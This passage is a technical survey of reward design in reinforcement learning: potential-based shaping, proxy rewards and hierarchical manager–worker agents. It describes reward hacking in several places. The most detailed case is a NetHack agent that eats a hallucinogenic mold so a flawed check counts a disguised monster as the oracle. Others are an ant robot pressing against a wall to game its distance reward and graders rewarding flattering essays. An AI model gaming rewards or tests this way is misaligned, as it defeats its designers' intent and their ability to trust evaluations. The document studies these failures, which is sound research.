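The guarantee holds only if the bonus has exactly this form, with a single potential for each state. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach an end state that it cannot leave and that gives no further reward, and the potential of this end state must be 0. (In Klassen's example, subtracting 9 from every potential, including the goal's, meets the condition on the end state without changing any bonus.) In the formula for the two ends, a non-zero Φ(sₙ) would remain in the total for an agent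 that finished but not for one that kept circling. The same problem arises with discounting if training stops at the goal, so 0 is the safe choice there too.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know more about their own environment to rule this out.

This leaves the choice of potential. The ideal would be the true value of each state, which the designer doesn't know, just as Dietterich's programmer didn't know the true value of each door. A wrong guess does less harm here, though, because it can slow learning down but cannot change the best policy. For a grid in which the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, Ng and colleagues used

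Φ = −t(4.5 − n)/5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With t = 50, the potential rises from −45 to −5, and each flag adds 10. The state includes the flags already collected, so walking over a flag again pays nothing.

A similar change could remove the StarCraft loop. If the potential were minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agents would lose as much while a shield regrew as they could gain by damaging it again. This would not work in CoastRunners, where the score was the task reward itself. Potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy is best for the task reward, and circling in the lagoon scored more than finishing the race.

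### Necessary steps that earn nothing

A designer could avoid all these loops by rewarding only the finished task. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies the effects of doing so. The title refers to tasks in which every route to the goal passes through a necessary step that earns no reward.

Their main test was a grid game with four agents and three lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The agents get a reward of 1 for each gem they collect and for reaching the exit, and lose 1 for dying. They have to cross lasers but get no reward for doing so.

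Molinghen and Lenaerts tried two methods that use sub-goals. HAVEN is hierarchical, with a manager that assigns sub-goals to the agents. MASER chooses sub-goals by their expected return and rewards the agents for reaching them. Over 16 training runs each, neither did better than VDN, which doesn't use sub-goals and had already failed on this map. When Molinghen and Lenaerts removed the unrewarded bottlenecks, both methods completed the task easily. They suspect that HAVEN and MASER can find sub-goals only where the environment already rewards them. This explanation is reasonable, but the failure was observed on only one map.

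Molinghen and Lenaerts ran a second experiment on a smaller map with two lasers, giving each agent a bonus the first time it crossed each beam. The bonus was potential-based, so it did not change which policy was best. With it, the agents learned a good policy much faster. They then delayed the bonus by one to four steps, and the agents did worse as the delay grew.

The amount of reward in an environment turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty. Molinghen and Lenaerts took a small maze with 101 possible moves, three of which led to the goal, and disabled up to four unrewarded moves. This raised the proportion of rewarded moves, but an agent exploring at random then reached the exit less often. A designer who wants to help the agent therefore has to know which steps are necessary and reward those promptly. Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that this requires knowledge of the particular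 problem, which may not be available.

### Hallucinating the oracle in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to get that knowledge from a language model. They used NetHack, a game in which the player explores a monster-filled dungeon whose layout changes every game. The hardest of their five tasks was to find the oracle, a character who lives deeper than the fifth level. The agent received 50 points for finding the oracle and nothing for the steps on the way. Before Motif, no one had reported meaningful progress on this task without learning from human demonstrations.

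NetHack prints a short message on some screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from the games of a partly trained agent and showed them in pairs to the language model Llama 2, which chose the message in each pair that was the better sign. They trained a small network on these choices to score each message, then trained a flat agent on a weighted sum of that score and the task reward.

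The bonus for a message shrank each time the message reappeared in the same game, to keep the agent from repeating itself. This reduces the reward from loops, but the bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The agent completed the oracle task in about 30% of games, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level. It survived, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters in the shape of other characters, so the agent next looked for a monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it declared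 the task complete.

The researchers varied the training to find out where this behaviour came from.

| Training | Result on the oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | The agent never found the trick |
| Task reward and bonus, original prompt | About 30% success, mostly by hallucination |
| Task reward and bonus, reworded prompt | The agent learned to go down the dungeon to the oracle |
| Task reward and bonus, with success counted only when the agent is not hallucinating | The agent still did well, at a lower success rate |

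An agent trained on the bonus alone played much as a careful person would. It killed more monsters, gained more experience and stayed alive longer than an agent trained on the game's score. Klissarov and colleagues therefore named the phenomenon "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour produce unacceptable behaviour when an agent optimises them together.

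The term fits the bonus better than it fits the task reward. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't cheat, but it learned nothing useful about the task, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the reward was sound. The test for the oracle was wrong from the start, like the ceiling camera that counted a hidden mess as a clean floor. The bonus made the agent skilful enough to survive for thousands of turns, which let it exploit the flaw. Correcting the test ruled out the trick without any change to the bonus, which also suggests that the error was in the task reward.

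The reworded prompt is more worrying for anyone who has to test such a system. It meant nearly the same as the original and made no significant difference on the ordinary task of maximising the game's score, so evaluating the agent on that task would not have revealed that one wording led it to the oracle and the other to a hallucinogen. The test was still flawed under the new wording, but the agent learned a policy that didn't exploit the flaw.

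### Why safe proxies are rare

Klissarov and colleagues could correct the oracle test once they knew about the trick. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could choose a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, that is safe in advance. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ for the two returns, the available policies include some π and π′ such that

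J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Whether a small inaccuracy is harmless also depends on the true values. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

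Even the safe proxy, which ignores the kitchen, fails once the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the true reward and the proxy. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time scores 1.5 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

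Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the agent may choose any probabilities for its actions. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and outside those two exceptions, small changes in the agent's probabilities can raise one reward's sum while lowering the other's. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. Potential-based shaping is safe in this sense because it preserves the ranking of policies.

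If the set of policies is finite, however, such as the set of all deterministic policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward, although a designer would still have to find it.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if no training process would encounter the two policies, and it treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. A hackable proxy therefore need not lead to hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents trained on deliberately flawed rewards hacked them in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but researchers still have to measure how often a given proxy fails in practice.

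### What a hierarchy adds

Flat and hierarchical agents share this problem because both optimise a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language model training, whether the reward comes from human ratings, another model's ratings or automatic checks. A hierarchy has more proxies, and they affect one another. None of the experiments above trained a flat and a hierarchical agent on the same faulty reward, so the differences described below are inferred from how the systems work, and their size has not been measured here.

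Potential-based shaping leaves a flat agent's best policy unchanged, but it can change a worker's. In Dietterich's maze, suppose the designer wrongly guesses a potential of −4 at the upper door and −3 at the lower. A flat agent that has learned the task fully still takes the upper door and reaches the goal in 5 moves, because the potential added when it reaches a door is subtracted when it moves on. A worker stops at the door, so the potential there stays in its score. Leaving aside the potential at the start, which is the same either way, it scores −3 − 4 = −7 at the upper door and −2 − 3 = −5 at the lower. It therefore takes the lower door, and the robot needs 8 moves. Setting both potentials to 0 would keep shaping from changing the worker's best policy, but the worker's own reward already favoured the lower door because it is nearer.

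Reusing options can also spread one mistake over many tasks. Suppose the first bicycle reward belonged to an option called "ride to the target", which a manager used for every stop on a delivery round. The bicycle would circle before each stop until a time limit ended the call. A flat agent whose neural network covers many situations can spread an error too, but a hierarchy reuses the faulty behaviour by design, even in tasks that didn't exist when the worker was trained. But the designer can also improve every stop by correcting the reward once and retraining one worker.

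A worker's goals also change while the manager is learning. Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus rewarded the same thing throughout an experiment, so watching the bicycle was enough to find the fault. The cleaning robot's manager might at first order "clear the floor" only in rooms without personal belongings, where the camera test would work well. If the manager later learned to give the same order in occupied offices, the worker would start putting phones in the bin, although neither the worker nor its test had changed.

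Changing sub-goals can make loops rewarding again. Suppose each sub-goal has its own potential, equal to minus the distance to the target, and targets A and B are 10 metres apart. Without discounting, a worker sent from A to B receives a bonus of 10. If the manager then sends it back to A, it receives another 10, because the bonuses around a loop cancel only while the sub-goal stays the same. A manager that kept alternating between the two sub-goals could keep raising the worker's score with no progress on the task.

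The cause of a bad result is also harder to find in a hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues could trace the hallucination trick by training on one reward at a time, rewording a prompt and correcting a test. A hierarchy with one manager and five workers has at least six rewards. If misalignment by composition also occurs between levels, which *Motif* did not test, checking each reward separately is not enough. If each of the six rewards has an original and a corrected version, there are 64 combinations, and each may need its own training run because a manager learns to rely on the habits of its particular workers. A worker's score on its own reward doesn't establish whether that worker caused the problem either, as Dietterich's maze showed.

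A hierarchy can also make some exploits impossible. In a finite environment, a deterministic manager choosing from a fixed set of options that no longer learn has only finitely many policies, and Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies exist in that case. A NetHack manager with options for exploring, fighting and descending, but none for eating corpses, could not have used the hallucinogen, though it might have gone hungry in a long game. This protection weakens if the workers keep learning, because their policies can then vary continuously and one of them may learn to eat the mold. MaestroMotif, a later system, extends Motif to a hierarchy of skills.

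## Essay writing under limited human feedback: how sub-goal errors add up

A manager that calls ten workers in a row can lose some of the task reward at each call. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain conditions these losses only add up. If each loss instead made the next one larger, even slightly wrong worker rewards could ruin a long task. Yan and Lipton use essay writing as a running example, but they ran no experiments.

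### An essay too long to grade

In the example, people score the system's writing during training but can reliably judge only short pieces. Yan and Lipton therefore split the work between a manager, which picks the essay's arguments, and workers, which write them out one at a time. Suppose the manager makes 10 choices and each worker then takes 100 steps, one per word. The essay has 1,000 steps, and Yan and Lipton assume that graders can judge at most 100 at once, the larger of the two numbers. A grader can judge one argument or an outline of all ten, but not the whole essay.

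The state is the text written so far. When the manager chooses an action such as "add an argument using X", a goal function turns it into a target state, the same text with the argument added. The worker then has 100 steps to reach the target. Each step earns an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, for qualities such as clear structure and well-chosen words. The manager's reward for the call is the total ordinary reward the worker collected, so the highest possible return for the whole essay is 1,000.

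Yan and Lipton take the graders' scores to be correct, which rules out a design gap. Their theorem concerns the delegation gap, because the worker's reward has an extra term that the manager's reward lacks:

worker reward = ordinary reward + κ, if the worker ends in the target state

where

κ = max(2 × manager steps × worker steps, C)

With 10 manager steps and 100 worker steps, κ is at least 2,000, twice the highest possible return for the essay.

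### Why the bonus is so large

Dietterich found that a fixed penalty for bad exits worked well in practice. A bonus for the only good exit gives the worker the same preferences, and Yan and Lipton calculate how large the bonus must be to guarantee a result.

Suppose first that κ is only 50. A draft that makes the assigned argument earns 40 in ordinary reward plus κ, for a total of 90. A more elegant draft that leaves the argument out earns 95, so the worker chooses that one. If the other nine arguments depend on the missing one, the essay might lose up to 900 later, but the worker's score doesn't include that loss.

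A bonus of 150 would settle this choice, since no worker can collect more than 100 in ordinary reward, but it would be too small for a worker that is still learning and sometimes misses its target. If the worker misses one time in ten, it loses 15 in expected bonus, while the essay may lose 90. The proof requires the worker's shortfall on its own reward to be at least as large as the damage to the essay. The total of 2,000 includes 1,000 for the damage from one miss and another 1,000 because a miss can also add to the error in the manager's estimates, which are deliberately optimistic during training.

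The constant C keeps a worker from risking its target for extra ordinary reward. Yan and Lipton define it as a number large enough that any policy maximising the ordinary reward plus C times the probability of reaching the target is certain to reach it. Suppose a flowery style earns 30 extra points but makes the worker miss its target one time in 100. At κ = 2,000, the style lowers the expected bonus by only 20, so the worker uses it. To prevent this, C has to exceed 3,000, and κ rises with it.

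In this example, the gamble would have been good for the essay, because it gains 30 points and loses at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. The larger bonus still makes the worker refuse it, because Yan and Lipton compare their system only with hierarchies whose workers always reach their targets.

### Why the losses add

The theorem limits the regret, which is the return that the system loses during training compared with the best of these goal-reaching hierarchies. The main step of the proof splits the expected loss from the first call onwards into three parts:

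- the ordinary reward that the first worker fails to collect;
- the later return that the essay loses if that worker stops in the wrong state;
- the loss from the second call onwards.

The third part is the same kind of quantity with one fewer call, so the same split applies again, and so on to the end of the essay. Each time, the remaining loss is multiplied by exactly 1, so the losses add up. If the factor were 1.5, they would compound, and the factor would reach about 58 after ten calls.

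Suppose that every worker falls 2 points short in ordinary reward and misses its target with probability 0.001. The essay then loses at most 2 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 3 points per call, or 30 points over ten calls. On its own reward, each worker falls short by 2 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 4 points per call, or 40 points over the ten calls. The workers' combined shortfall is therefore an upper limit on the essay's loss, and training each worker to do better on its own reward lowers that limit.

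With a standard learning algorithm for the workers, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of essays, so 100 times as many essays reduces the upper bound on the average loss per essay to about a tenth.

The limit would still be far too high to be useful for real essays. It grows with the square root of the number of states that a worker can reach, and a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ different texts of 100 words. It also grows with the number of different subtasks. The method has an advantage over a flat agent when many subtasks are identical and each has few states, as in a maze of similar rooms, but neither is true of essays.

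The theorem also reverses the division of labour that Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which people carefully evaluate the top level and the lower levels learn from automatic rewards. In the theorem's setting, people score only the workers' pieces, and the manager learns from the sum of those scores.

### The question Leike and colleagues asked

Yan and Lipton relate their additive result to earlier speculation by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. However, Leike and colleagues asked about a different kind of error, and they did not claim in their passage on the subject that errors multiply.

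Leike and colleagues proposed training agents to help people evaluate other agents. For example, a person judging a fantasy novel written by one agent could use another to summarise the plot and check the grammar. People would train the helper first, on these simpler tasks, and could repeat the process to train a series of increasingly capable agents. Leike and colleagues asked whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in training the next, or whether training could reduce them, perhaps by using several helpers or teaching agents to look for such mistakes.

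In that scheme, a wrong plot summary could lead the person to reward the wrong novel. Yan and Lipton exclude this kind of error by assuming that graders judge short pieces accurately. Their theorem shows how losses combine when workers perform imperfectly but grading is accurate, so the effect of faulty grading remains an open question.

### Adding up wrong exit values

Losses from wrong pseudo-rewards at the exits in Dietterich's maze add up in a similar way. For a single call, the loss was at most max(V − p) − min(V − p), where p is the pseudo-reward at an exit and V is the true value of continuing from there. The following argument, which is not in either paper, extends that bound to many calls. V(x) is now the best possible return from exit x if every later worker could choose its exit freely.

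Imagine a manager that always calls the subtask that the best hierarchy would call from its present state. In the first call, the worker may choose the wrong exit. This costs at most that call's limit, B₁, provided that everything afterwards goes as well as possible from the exit it reached. The second call starts from there and may cost up to B₂ more, and so on until the task ends after n calls:

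total loss ≤ B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

This hypothetical manager does not compensate for its workers' systematic errors. A real manager that has learned to maximise the correct task reward with the same workers will do at least as well, so its loss has the same limit.

Suppose a robot has to cross five copies of the maze, where each goal is the start of the next copy. Each Exit call can lose at most 4 moves, and each GotoGoal call loses none because it has only one exit, so the whole journey can lose at most 20 moves. If a subtask never ends, or if the manager calls subtasks forever, as in the looping version of the maze, the sum gives no useful limit.

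Parr (2013), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, proved a related result, with discounted rewards, for his method of giving the manager a set of variants of each subtask. For any values the exits might have, the set contains a policy in which changing one action would gain at most ε. A manager that chooses among these policies loses at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

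At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 10.

The difficulty is the number of policies. The simplest method divides the possible exit values into a grid and prepares a policy for each point. If the values range over 100 points and ε is 1, a region with two exits needs 10,000 policies and one with three needs a million. Parr reduces the number by searching for the exit values that the existing policies handle worst and adding a policy for them.

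In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012), the manager instead passes the worker a function that gives the value of each exit state. The worker can ignore anything that it cannot affect or that makes no difference to the manager's later return. In the essay, this function would give higher values to endings that help the next argument, and the worker would not need a bonus of 2,000 for one particular text.

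### When the task reward is wrong

All these limits measure the loss in task reward. They do not limit how far the result falls short of the intended objective.

Suppose the manager can choose between two outlines, and its workers carry out either one perfectly. The first would produce an essay worth 600 to readers, but graders would score it at 500. The second repeats points that graders like, so they would score its essay at 700, although it would be worth only 50 to readers. The manager chooses the second outline, and readers get 550 less value. Every per-call limit is 0 because no worker made a mistake.

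If a designer knew that the task reward was never wrong by more than ε for any policy, adding 2ε to the sum would again give an upper limit on the loss. This is because the reward could underrate the best policy by up to ε and overrate the manager's chosen policy by up to ε. In this example, ε would have to be at least 650, so the limit would allow a loss of 1,300, which is more than the essay could ever have been worth.

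### Compounding errors

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of language-model agents on long tasks, describes the decline in their performance as "not merely additive" because small error rates compound across dependent steps. This does not contradict Yan and Lipton's theorem, because the two results concern different quantities.

Suppose a task has 100 required sub-goals, and the workers meet each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability of meeting all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if each sub-goal is worth 1 point by itself, the expected return is 99 out of 100.

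The errors cost much more if the task pays 100 points for meeting every sub-goal and nothing otherwise. The additive limit still holds in this case, because each call has a small probability of a miss that costs at most 100 points:

| Chance of missing each sub-goal | Chance of meeting all 100 | Expected loss, 1 point per sub-goal | Expected loss, all or nothing | Additive limit, all or nothing |
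|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1 |

At a miss rate of 1%, the limit on the loss equals the whole return, so it guarantees nothing. At lower rates, it is close to the actual loss. So whether an additive guarantee is useful depends on both how often misses occur and how much return a single miss can lose.

Longer tasks make this worse in two ways. An essay with 20 arguments has twice as many chances of a miss as one with 10, and each miss can lose up to twice as much return. At a miss rate of 0.001, the part of the limit due to missed targets rises from 10 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 10 to 20 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 40. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) finds the same growth with the square of the task's length in agents that learn by copying an expert. This growth, known as error compounding, arises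 when an agent cannot recover from a mistake, and no imitation algorithm can avoid it in the worst case without further assumptions.

The figure of 37% is only a rough guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may recover from an error, and that dependence between errors can make the true probability much higher or lower. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 task attempts by ten language models. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, from which the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long. It succeeded on only 22.2%, perhaps because it tended to persist in its mistakes. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula would predict about 34%. This average combines very different models, so it is not a clean test, but it suggests that some models decline no faster than the formula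 predicts.

The formula also means that small improvements matter more on long tasks, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps.

### Only as good as the goal function

For the guarantee, Yan and Lipton assume that some worker policy can reach every target with certainty, and they concede that the trained system is "only as good as the goal function" that supplies the targets.

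The large bonus causes problems when a target is hard to reach. A worker with a 6% chance of reaching it can expect 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 in bonus, so it would give up all 100 points of ordinary reward for that chance. The manager's estimates also become too low, because the algorithm subtracts κ for every miss. If even the best worker reaches a target only half the time, the manager eventually undervalues that order by about 1,000 and may avoid a sub-goal worth attempting.

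Each target is also a single state, which for an essay means one exact text, although a writer could make the same argument in many ways. If the test accepted any text that made the argument, the worker would choose among those texts by ordinary reward alone. Some of them might lead into the next argument better than others, but the worker would not know which, as in Dietterich's example of the two doors.

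The bonus that keeps workers from abandoning good sub-goals also keeps them on bad ones, as long as those are reachable. Suppose the manager orders an argument based on a made-up survey, and the graders notice and give 0 for every word of it. A worker that writes the argument still earns the 2,000 bonus, while one that writes something true instead earns at most 100. No penalty within the range of the ordinary reward can change that choice. The manager receives 0 for the call and may learn to order a better argument, if the goal function offers one.

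More training does not remove this kind of loss. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) proves that the regret of a manager with a fixed set of options has two parts. The first is the return lost while the manager learns to use the options. The second is the difference in return between the best policy overall and the best policy the options can express, and it recurs for as long as the system runs. If the best possible essay earns 900 and the best one under the goal function earns 700, the system loses 200 on every essay even when the manager and workers are fully trained.

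Yan and Lipton suggest a partial remedy for designers who have several candidate goal functions. One might build essays from supporting arguments and another from objections and replies. The system tries them all and keeps an optimistic estimate for each, equal to its average return so far plus a margin for what the workers have yet to learn. This margin shrinks with practice. If the first candidate averages 500 with a margin of 150 and the second averages 560 with a margin of 40, the system tries the first one next, because its estimate is 650 and the second's is 600. Over time, the system's average return approaches that of the best candidate.

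This method can only choose goal functions already on its list. It judges them by the task reward, so if graders prefer flattering essays, it will favour the goal function that produces them. Yan and Lipton leave learning good goal functions to future research. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which divides long tasks into the smallest possible steps to reduce errors, likewise takes the definition of a step as given.

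### Comparing drafts and comparing outlines

Everything so far assumes that graders give numerical scores. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two outputs instead, and comparisons of short pieces may not be enough.

Suppose a draft that argues about cost is worth 60 points, a draft that argues about fairness is worth 20, and either can earn up to 10 more for style. When a grader compares two drafts of the same argument, the base points cancel out and only the difference in style matters. The comparisons would come out the same if the cost argument were worth 20 and the fairness argument 60. A manager that learns from these comparisons by a fixed rule would therefore choose the same argument in both cases and lose 40 points in one of them. Yan and Lipton prove that no number of such comparisons is sure to solve the problem. Numerical scores avoid it because they show that one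 argument is worth more than the other.

The manager therefore needs its own feedback, unless comparisons of drafts already reveal every quality on which the outlines differ. For the fantasy novel, Leike and colleagues suggested feedback on spelling, fluency and tone at the lower level and on plot and character development at the higher one. They also suggested that a system could write a plan for a person to approve before another part of the system carried it out.

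A grader who compares two outlines has to imagine the finished essays, and Yan and Lipton consider two ways of doing this. The grader can ask how good each essay would be if the current workers wrote it, which requires tracking their abilities as they improve. Or the grader can assume that every argument will be written perfectly, which is easier but favours ambitious outlines that the workers may handle badly. For example, an outline that relies on a difficult statistical argument might be the better one if written perfectly, but the worse one if the current workers wrote it.

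Asking graders to imagine perfect workers gives them an easier question than asking them to allow for the workers' present abilities, but it requires more data. Halving the part of the error bound that depends on comparisons of drafts takes sixteen times as many comparisons with the easier question and four times as many with the harder one. Yan and Lipton advise against using comparisons of outlines if comparisons of drafts are enough by themselves.

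Comparisons also make the bonus harder to set, because the designer can no longer add κ to a score. Yan and Lipton assume that graders will give enough weight to reaching the target if instructed to, which means at least 2,000 points in the example. A grader would then have to prefer almost any draft that makes the assigned argument to the most elegant draft that leaves it out. Graders who think the argument is bad would have to follow the same instruction, and could object only when comparing outlines.

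## Simulated robots: sub-goals that are unreachable or wrongly measured

Researchers who train simulated robots cannot assume, as Yan and Lipton did, that the worker can reach every target, because the manager may set one that is behind a wall or too far away to reach before the next target. The usual test robot is a four-legged "ant" with two motors in each leg. It has to learn to walk and to find its way at the same time.

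### The ant and its two rewards

In 2018, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested the ant on three obstacle courses that later work adopted:

- In Ant Maze, the ant starts at one end of a U-shaped corridor and has to reach the other end.
- In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and its target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into the passage and closes it. It has to go round to the left and push the block out of the way to the right.
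- In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

They also used Ant Gather, an older task in which the ant earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb.

In their system, HIRO, the manager names a new target every few steps. It expresses the target as a displacement g from the present state s, covering the ant's position, the orientation of its body and the angles of its joints. After each step the worker receives

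worker reward = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The program then updates the displacement so that the target stays where it was:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

For example, if the manager's sub-goal is to move 4 units north and the ant moves 1 unit north, the worker receives a reward of −3 and has 3 units left.

The task reward has a similar form. If the ant is at (x, y) and the final target is at (x*, y*), each step gives

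task reward = −√((x* − x)² + (y* − y)²)

with height added in Ant Fall. The manager receives the sum of these rewards over all the steps between one order and the next. The two formulas are easy to confuse because both measure distance, but the worker's measures the distance to the manager's latest target and the manager's measures the distance to the end of the course.

Even the task reward can mislead a short-sighted manager. In Ant Maze the ant starts at (0, 0) and the test target is at (0, 16), on the other side of a wall. The corridor's centre line is 48 units long. At the first corner, a third of the way along, the ant is 22.6 units from the target and earns less per step than it did at the start. The manager has to accept this lower reward to get a higher total over the 500-step episode. An ant that stays pressed against the wall, 12 units from the target, earns −6,000 over the episode.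 An ant that walks the corridor at a steady pace averages about −15 per step on the way and roughly 0 per step after it arrives, so, ignoring discounting, it does better if it arrives within about 400 steps.

Over ten training runs of 10 million steps each, HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at Ant Maze, 92% at Ant Push and 66% at Ant Fall. A flat agent made almost no progress. Only one of the rival methods that Nachum and colleagues adapted for comparison came near HIRO on any course, succeeding in 56% of attempts at Ant Push.

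### Four ways a target can go wrong

Suppose the ant in Ant Maze stands at (0, 3), just south of the wall, and the manager sets a target at (0, 13), just north of it. The target is 10 units away in a straight line but 32 units away by the route around the wall. Suppose the ant also walks half a unit per step and gets a new target every ten steps. If it sets off around the wall, after ten steps it will be 11.2 units from the target in a straight line, so its reward will have fallen. If it presses against the wall, it will be 9 units away. A well-trained worker therefore presses against the wall, which is reward hacking. A better measure of distance or a nearer target would prevent this.

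HIRO's formula can also mismeasure a target that is easy to reach, because it gives position and posture the same weight. Only position matters for crossing a maze, but a worker that reaches the right spot with its posture off by a total of 1.5 receives −1.5, which is worse than the −1 it would receive for stopping 1 unit short in exactly the right posture.

If a target is 10 units away on open ground, the ant walks straight towards it but falls short, because it can cover only 5 units before the next order. The ant has made as much progress as it could, but targets like this make learning harder. A worker rewarded only for arriving would get no reward for such orders and learn nothing from them. With HIRO's distance reward, the worker does learn, but the manager still has to sort through a large set of distant targets, many of which make the worker do the same thing.

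The effect of an order can also change during training. Early on, the order "4 units north" might make the ant stumble 1 unit north. HIRO stores that experience and reuses it later, when the worker may be able to walk all 4 units, so the record understates what the order now achieves. HIRO corrects the record by replacing the order. It considers ten candidates: the original order, the displacement that actually occurred, and eight random displacements near the actual one. It chooses the candidate that would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions, which in this example would probably be "1 unit north". Without the correction, the system still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

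Nachum and colleagues also tried to keep the meaning of sub-goals constant by training the worker alone for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This helped in Ant Gather, where the ant does much the same thing throughout. It hurt performance on the obstacle courses, where different stages call for different movements that a frozen worker could not learn.

The last error is a sub-goal that specifies a place but no time. Suppose a platform shuttles across a gap and stands at the near edge only from step 8 to step 10, and the manager names the spot where the platform will be. A worker that earns reward for closeness at every step gains by arriving early, so it reaches the spot at step 5 and falls into the gap. It would have crossed if it had arrived while the platform was there. As with the wall, the worker maximises its reward but defeats the purpose of the sub-goal. In 2021 Gürtler, Büchler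 and Martius proposed timed sub-goals, in which the manager also specifies when the worker should arrive. The ant courses do not test for this error, since nothing in them moves unless the ant pushes it.

The two kinds of error respond differently to more training. Training makes a worker better at pressing against walls and rushing into gaps, because those behaviours exploit its reward. Distant targets and outdated records only hinder learning, and they matter less as the worker becomes competent and its behaviour settles.

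### When no target describes the right behaviour

HIRO's manager sets targets in the same terms as the ant's observations of its own body. This would be hard to do for a robot that sees through a camera, because the manager would have to produce a complete target image. Designers therefore compress the state into a few numbers and have the manager set targets in that smaller space. If the compression drops something important, the manager cannot specify some behaviours. For example, a manager that could set only an east–west coordinate could not send the ant north.

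Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much return can be lost through such a compression. They compared two managers that each make a decision every c steps. The first can choose any behaviour for the next c steps. The second can only choose targets in the compressed space, and the worker turns each target into a behaviour. The loss is the largest difference, across all starting states, between the two managers' best returns.

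To limit this loss, take any state and any behaviour that the first manager might choose there. Find the target whose resulting behaviour matches it most closely, and measure the remaining mismatch by how far the two behaviours differ in the probabilities they give to later states. A mismatch of 0 means that they lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and a mismatch of 1 means that they never lead to the same state. The measure averages over the c steps and gives most weight to the last, because everything afterwards starts from there. If the mismatch is never more than ε, then

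loss ≤ 2γR_max ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

where R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can give. (This is a simplified but equivalent form of the bound in the paper.)

With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and an order every ten steps, the limit is about 2,070ε. A mismatch of 0.001 can therefore reduce the return by at most about 2 points. At 0.1 the limit is 207, but all returns in this case lie between −100 and 100, so no two can differ by more than 200 anyway. The guarantee is therefore useful only for compressions that lose almost nothing.

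The bound is also pessimistic, because it requires the targets to reproduce every behaviour, including useless ones. If the task reward depended only on how far east the ant went, the manager with the east–west coordinate might lose no reward, but the bound would still count the missing northward walk as a complete mismatch.

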